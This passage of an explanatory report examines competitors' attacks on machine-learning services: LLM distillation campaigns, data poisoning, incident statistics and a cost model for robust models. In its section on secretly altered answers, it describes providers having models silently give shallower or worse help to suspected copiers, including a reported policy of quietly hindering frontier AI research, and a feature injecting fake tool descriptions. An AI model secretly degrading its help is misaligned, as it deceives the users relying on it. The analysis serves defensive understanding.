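If the fall came from failed attempts rather than from copiers giving up, the same money now buys a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning. Alibaba's campaign from May to July cost an estimated $9.1m or more at list prices. Under that assumption, collecting as much today would cost at least $91m, more than the estimated $79m for the computing used to train GPT-4.

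Honest customers bear some of the burden. Anthropic warns developers that they may have to adjust programs that shorten or rewrite earlier parts of a conversation. The detection software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, so a customer that sends a million could have up to 1,000 blocked. If each request cost one cent, the customer would pay $10 for the blocked ones, and the interruptions would probably be a bigger problem than the charge.

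### Secretly altered answers

The agencies advise providers to alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and SecureWorld describes three ways to do this. The model can reason less deeply, reach the correct answer by a different route, or vary its style. The agencies advise against telling the customer, because a copier who knew about the change would find a way around it, but they want providers to tell safety researchers about any changes.

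Changing the reasoning that leads to a correct answer does little harm to an honest customer, but it may not hinder a copier much either, since Javaheri and colleagues found that mild alterations lost most of their effect after reinforcement learning. Shallower reasoning would harm both more. If a vendor wrongly suspected a supermarket chain of copying and secretly gave it worse forecasts, the chain would suffer the same kind of harm that a rival retailer might pay someone to cause.

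Secrecy also removes a way of correcting mistakes, because customers don't complain about changes they haven't noticed. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that customers can complain when they see a wrongful refusal, and that such complaints have made Anthropic's filters more accurate.

It is uncertain how long the secrecy would last. One reader of the essay argued that a Chinese developer would need only a few hours to recognise the weakened answers, and another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the full version. The second reader's objection is reasonable for a copier with one account, but a copier with thousands could send the same question from many of them and compare the answers, unless the provider had flagged them all.

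Anthropic has come closest to using this method openly. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that the model would, without telling users, give them less effective help with developing frontier language models. This rule was aimed at competing research in general, while requests that looked like distillation went to an older model, with a notice to the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the research restriction visible too (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It explained that invisible restrictions could be narrower, and so affect fewer honest users, because attackers can't test them. Despite this reversal, the agencies recommended secrecy three months later.

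Two other signs suggest that providers try to spoil copiers' data. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March 2026. In that code, the blogger alex000kim found a feature that could add descriptions of fake software tools to the model's instructions, so that anyone training a model on recorded traffic would use false material (*Claude Code source leak*, 2026). Anthropic could switch the feature on or off, and the code does not show how many customers it affected. Google has said that it uses real-time defences meant to make a copier's model perform worse, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*, but it hasn't said whether these change what customers receive. No provider seems to have confirmed that it secretly gives worse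 answers to customers it suspects of distillation.

### Making sabotage less useful

A provider can limit poisoning by recording where its data came from and checking that nobody has changed it since. Six of the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with a digital fingerprint for each picture, which no longer matches if someone replaces the picture. Fingerprints can't identify pictures that were misleading from the start, and they are little use for sales figures, which change every day. A supermarket chain could instead compare its recorded sales with deliveries and stock counts. Someone trying to hide demand, as in Naveiro's simulation, would then have to falsify the stock records too.

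Using more than one supplier protects a client even if nobody catches the attacker. In the earlier example, bad forecasts cost the chain $400,000 in sales and earned a rival retailer $30,000 before the $20,000 cost of the attack. Suppose the chain buys a second forecast and halves its losses by investigating when the two disagree. The rival then earns $15,000 and loses $5,000 on the attack, even if it is never punished. At a 25 per cent margin, the second forecast saves the chain $50,000 in profit, so it must cost less than that to pay for itself. If the chain expected such an attack once in ten years, it could justify spending only $5,000 a year on this protection, although a second forecast also guards against ordinary mistakes.

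Using two suppliers helps less if both rely on the same data. A false weather feed could mislead both forecasters in the same direction, and the chain would be reassured because their forecasts agreed.

### Copiers, saboteurs and displaced attacks

| Measure | Effect on a copier | Effect on a saboteur | Where the attack may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Weak, since ordinary queries may be legal | Strong, if the victim can identify a saboteur within reach | To hired attackers abroad |
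| Terms against competing use | Some, if the copier has assets to lose | Very little | To resellers |
| Linking related accounts | Strong, since copying takes many queries | Weak, since one attack may be enough | To providers that check less |
| Protecting hidden reasoning | Moderate | None | To older or less protected models |
| Checking data sources | None | Strong against poisoning | To data that nobody checks |
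| A second supplier | None | Moderate | To data that both suppliers use |

A copier can switch victims easily, as Zhipu did, because it wants a capable model and doesn't much care whose. It is still worse off after switching if the next model is less capable. If all the leading providers had equally good defences, the copier would have to settle for an older model or do more of the work itself.

A saboteur has less choice of victim. A vendor that wants a particular contract gains nothing by damaging a company that isn't bidding for it, and a retailer benefits only if a nearby competitor runs out of stock. Strong defences are therefore more likely to make a saboteur change its method than choose another victim. For example, it might stop corrupting a competitor's data and spread false stories about the competitor's service instead.

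## How common such attacks are

A company needs some idea of how often competitors attack to judge whether a defence is worth its price, but there seems to be no count of such attacks on machine learning services. The closest figure is for ordinary online services and comes from Cloudflare, which protects websites against distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, where many computers flood a target with traffic. In its *DDoS threat report for 2025 Q2*, 71 per cent of attacked customers said they did not know who had attacked them. Of the other 29 per cent, 63 per cent blamed competitors, which is about 18 per cent of all respondents.

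| Suspected attacker | Share of those who named one | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor | 63% | 18% |
| A government, or a group it sponsors | 21% | 6% |
| The company itself, by accident | 5% | 1.5% |
| Extortionists | 5% | 1.5% |
| Angry customers or users | 5% | 1.5% |
| Unknown | – | 71% |

These answers are suspicions, so the true share could be much lower or higher. If half of the customers who blamed a competitor were wrong, and competitors carried out none of the unexplained attacks, the share would be 9 per cent. If every suspicion was right, and the unexplained attacks had the same mix of causes as the others, it would be 63 per cent.

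Victims have little evidence of who attacked them. Cloudflare traced most floods of web requests in that quarter to known botnets, but recognizing a botnet does not show who used it, whether its owner or someone renting it. Investigators in the ChronoPay case, by contrast, had a confession.

The figure also covers only customers who had been attacked. If a tenth of Cloudflare's customers were attacked that quarter, the 18 per cent who blamed a competitor would be less than 2 per cent of all customers. Companies that expect attacks are probably more likely to buy protection, so the rate among businesses in general could be even lower.

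Customers in gaming, gambling and cryptocurrency were especially likely to blame competitors. In these industries an attack can win customers for a competitor immediately, because a player whose game server fails can join another within minutes, while a supermarket chain under contract can't switch providers so quickly. Cloudflare's customers were reporting general floods of traffic, so their reports don't show how often anyone corrupts a model's data or copies its answers.

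Most floods are also brief. Cloudflare (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the network attacks it blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes. An outage that short would hardly affect a chain that orders once a day, although Cloudflare warns that systems can take hours or days to recover. This later report has no survey of suspected attackers, and it emphasises politics more. Media companies were the most attacked industry, which Cloudflare connects with their coverage of Iran, Ukraine and the football World Cup.

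The same report describes a police operation in 21 countries that targeted more than 75,000 users of flood-for-hire services and led to four arrests. Demand for these services is clearly large and the risk of arrest seems small, but nobody has said how many of the 75,000 users were businesses.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who build machine learning systems at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model theft. A large retailer worried that someone might reverse-engineer its algorithm. None chose the recovery of training data by a malicious provider, even though ten of the 28 bought machine learning as a service.

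In the interviews, the researchers asked about fears and readiness, but not about who had attacked whom. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. Most of their security engineers could not detect an attack on a model, so some organisations may have been attacked without knowing it. The sample included many organisations in sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, but no start-ups.

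The survey in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* came closer to measuring attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone get around an AI system at work. Twenty-four (17 per cent) said yes, but most of the cases they described did not involve someone getting around an AI system.

| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on a machine learning model | 5 |
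| A data breach | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

None of the five attacks on models clearly involved a competitor. In one, job applicants had flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One respondent said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The last was sabotage by employees of a partner company who labelled training data. They feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed the work or labelled the data badly.

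This is weak evidence that competitors rarely attack. If 2 per cent of similar practitioners had been attacked by a competitor, a random sample of 139 would still contain no victims about 6 per cent of the time, so even finding none would not rule out that rate. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. One or two of the nine unclear replies could also involve competitors.

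Asking people how much they worry is even less informative. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Practitioners rated it well below the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned.

Five of the practitioners who took model theft seriously mentioned a competitor's profit when explaining why. Another practitioner worried that clients could learn about one another through membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on a particular record. Any vendor that trains one model on data from several competing companies faces this risk.

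Two newer studies consulted experts and system owners. One of them, *FRAME*, ranked the risks to six working systems, including a marketplace's model that decides which product reviews to show first. The people who ran that model agreed that its greatest risk was manipulated reviews, which could promote one seller's products or harm another's. They worried less about slowdowns, because users would notice them quickly. The ranking combines how feasible an attack is with how much damage it would do, so a high score doesn't mean the attack happens often.

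For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what companies should record when someone attacks an AI agent. They write that research on attacks is extensive but documented incidents in working systems are relatively few, and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. In the Ticketmaster and Astros cases, too, the intruders simply logged in. However, the studies the paper cites for this preference date from 2023 and 2024, before companies gave AI agents as much access to their systems as they do now.

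### What incident collections contain

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* found 26 attack scenarios in it, dated from 2016 to 2024. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security specialists, later put the total at 57 "real-world case studies".

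Many of these are exercises. MITRE labels each case as either an exercise or an incident and names the actor where it can. Of the 12 consecutive cases numbered 25 to 36, eight are exercises, in which researchers or security companies tested a weakness. One of them is the study by Carlini and colleagues on buying lapsed web addresses. The other four are incidents:

- Thieves used stolen passwords to reach companies' language models and resold the access.
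- Someone uploaded models containing malicious software to Hugging Face.
- Criminals altered company logos on fake websites to get past a detector of such sites.
- A criminal group sold a tool that fakes identity documents and video selfies.

MITRE lists the actor as unknown in the first three attacks and names the criminal group in the fourth. None of the descriptions suggests a business competitor, and each attack makes sense as ordinary crime. The altered logos show how simple real attacks can be. The criminals seem to have edited them by hand, which fooled one part of the detector, but other parts still caught the websites.

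The growth of ATLAS is a poor guide to the growth of attacks, because the catalogue grows when more people work on it, even if attackers do nothing new. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit more than 20 new case studies to a project with 16 partner organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

The AI Incident Database, to which volunteers add cases from news reports, is broader. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that it also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the database's main fields, which cover who allegedly developed the system, who used it and whom it harmed. These fields don't include the attacker or the motive, so anyone counting attacks by competitors would have to read the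 reports one by one.

The result would depend heavily on a few people's reading habits. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the top seven submitters supplied more than 70 per cent of the incidents, and one person supplied 23 per cent. One of the seven is a combined entry for all anonymous submitters. Most incidents involved American companies' systems. If a forecasting vendor in Poland lost a client after an attack, the incident would probably not appear.

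Raff, Benaroch and Farris selected eight cases, mainly from ATLAS, for a paper on whether companies need to defend their models. One of the eight involved a competitor. In that case, Google presented evidence in 2011 that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results by tracking what people searched for in their browsers. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described, and the dispute did not go to court. Of the other seven, only one was an attack for gain, a tax fraud in China that used faked faces to obtain $77m. The rest were academic tests or weaknesses that outsiders found and reported.

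| Source | Cases | Attacks outside research and testing | Competitor identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' survey | 24 | 5 on models, at least 2 of them doubtful | None |
| ATLAS, numbers 25 to 36 | 12 | 4 | None, with 3 actors unknown |
| Raff and colleagues' selection | 8 | 2 | 1, which denied it |

These numbers are too small and too selective to estimate a rate. Most of the attackers in collections of "real-world" attacks on AI appear to be researchers and criminals. Including the large copying campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 would add far more competitors, but those campaigns involved copying rather than sabotage.

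### Whether a resistant model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that if attacks are this rare, most companies might do better to ignore them when choosing a model. A robust model is one that outsiders can't reliably push into a wrong answer. It usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs because it ignores weak patterns that are useful but easy to fake, so a company has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for protection.

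Suppose that the standard model is right on a share *A* of ordinary inputs and that attackers tamper with a share *p* of all inputs. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a mistake caused by an attack costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds, so its average cost per prediction is

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

The resistant model has a lower accuracy, *A* − *z*, but attacks make no difference to it. It is wrong on a share 1 − *A* + *z* of all inputs, whether or not anyone has tampered with them, and its average cost is

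[*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*] × (1 − *A* + *z*)

The company breaks even when the two costs are equal. Subtracting [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*] × (1 − *A*) from both leaves

*c*ₐ*pA* = *z* × [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*]

The left side is what the company saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes. The largest accuracy loss worth accepting is therefore

*z* = *c*ₐ*pA* ÷ [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*]

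(Raff and colleagues' printed version of the general equation leaves out a *z*, but their result for equal costs is correct.)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and attacked on 1 per cent of its predictions, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so the resistant model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Because resistant models often lose more accuracy than that, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

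A rival retailer's attack would probably be narrower and aimed at the forecasts that matter most. Suppose the rival corrupts only one forecast in 10,000, but each resulting mistake costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. Then *z* is 0.0095 ÷ 1.0099, or about 0.94 points. This justifies almost exactly the same sacrifice as the more common attack whose mistakes cost less, because *z* depends mainly on frequency multiplied by cost.

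The table applies this to a chain that makes a million forecasts a year, with invented costs of $10 for an ordinary mistake and $1,000 for one caused by a competitor.

| Model | Ordinary mistakes | Mistakes on attacked forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 95% accurate | $499,950 | $100,000 | $599,950 |
| Resistant, 94.5% accurate | $549,945 | $5,500 | $555,445 |
| Resistant, 94% accurate | $599,940 | $6,000 | $605,940 |

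Half a point of accuracy is a good price for protection here, and a full point is slightly too much.

The example assumes that the competitor attacks every year. If the chain expects an attack in only one year out of ten, the average *p* falls to one in 100,000 and *z* to about 0.09 points, so the resistant model would have to be 94.91 per cent accurate, and few would be. Some attacks also fail. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most a third of the time, while those with full knowledge always succeeded. If the competitor attacks every year and a third of its attempts succeed, *z* is about 0.31 points.

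A resistant model also costs more to train, because it can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. In the example, the 94.5 per cent model saves $44,505 a year. If the standard model costs $1,000 to train and the resistant one costs $100,000, the extra $99,000 takes more than two years to recover, and longer if the vendor has to retrain the model every few months.

The argument is strongest for an ordinary client, but it rests on guesses about *p*. Raff and colleagues set the frequency of poisoning at about zero, and they say such values come partly from their own judgement. Their conclusion that poisoning is unrealistic therefore isn't evidence that it is rare.

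Raff and colleagues also argue that a copied model will always be behind the original, so a competitor might as well build its own. That argument has held up poorly. If Anthropic's disclosures are even roughly accurate, several well-funded developers decided that copying was worthwhile. Raff and colleagues' calculations about accuracy don't settle whether it is, because a model can resist tampering and still be easy to copy.

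Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, for companies whose systems offer attackers a large reward, such as banks, and for commercially successful companies whose models many customers build on. A large forecasting vendor would fall into the last group. The supermarket chain could then reasonably ignore attacks on models, while its vendor would have reason to spend money resisting them, since one corrupted model could mislead many clients at once.

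For everyone else, they recommend cheaper measures, such as digital signatures on training data and limits on who can use a model. They also advise every company to check a random sample of predictions carefully to put an upper limit on *p*. If 300 random checks find no tampering, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 checks that find no tampering. A careful competitor could therefore attack too rarely for an ordinary audit to detect, and a checker who finds a wrong forecast still has to work out whether anyone caused it.

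### Silent victims and false accusations

Many victims would not recognise an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that detecting one may take machine learning expertise that security teams lack. Organisations may also have little incentive to look for attacks or disclose them. A vendor that admits that its forecasts were corrupted gives its clients a reason to leave, and may show other attackers what works.

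Companies' formal disclosures don't show how common these attacks are either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose, quotes an April 2026 filing in which a company told investors that it always faces "known and unknown cybersecurity risks and threats". That would be true no matter how often competitors had attacked the company, if at all.

Other errors make attacks seem more common than they are. One practitioner in Grosse and colleagues' survey described a security model that got worse after retraining, which looked like poisoning. The cause was a badly configured filter that had let in too many examples of one family of malware. A company that made the same mistake while losing customers to a competitor might easily suspect the competitor.

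When real attacks are rare, even careful investigators will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 forecasting services fail badly and that competitors caused two of the failures. Investigators recognise one of the two, and wrongly blame a competitor for 1 per cent of the other 998, or about ten. That makes 11 suspected attacks, of which ten never happened. If only one suspicion in ten becomes public, people will hear of about one case. The public count would then be close to the true number of attacks, but the accused company would probably be innocent.

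Some false accusations may be deliberate. An accusation can benefit the accuser whether or not it is true, as in the disputes over OpenEvidence and over copied models. But a false one is risky because it invites a countersuit and draws attention to the accuser's own weaknesses.

This motive matters less in Cloudflare's survey, because a customer who tells its security company that "a competitor" was responsible names nobody and wins no business by it. Wrong answers are more likely to be honest mistakes, such as blaming the company that seems to have benefited.

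Better records would make these attacks easier to count, but companies have lacked a common format for them. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found no guidance on how to describe an AI security incident and proposed a standard form. It recommends recording weaknesses separately from incidents, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. Without that distinction, two people could count the same events differently. In September 2024, MITRE opened a website for sharing reports of AI incidents (MITRE CTID, 2024).

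Pustozerova and colleagues say there is still no standard for reporting attacks on AI agents, and the experts they consulted worried that reports could leak data. A company might hesitate to describe its system in detail if a competitor could read the description. Evidence of an attack may also be deleted before anyone notices the attack. European law requires companies to keep certain records of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but someone who corrupts an agent's memory a little at a time may go unnoticed for longer.

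The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The reporting article has applied since August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A supermarket's demand forecaster would probably not count as high-risk, and sales lost to a nearby competitor would probably not count as a serious incident.
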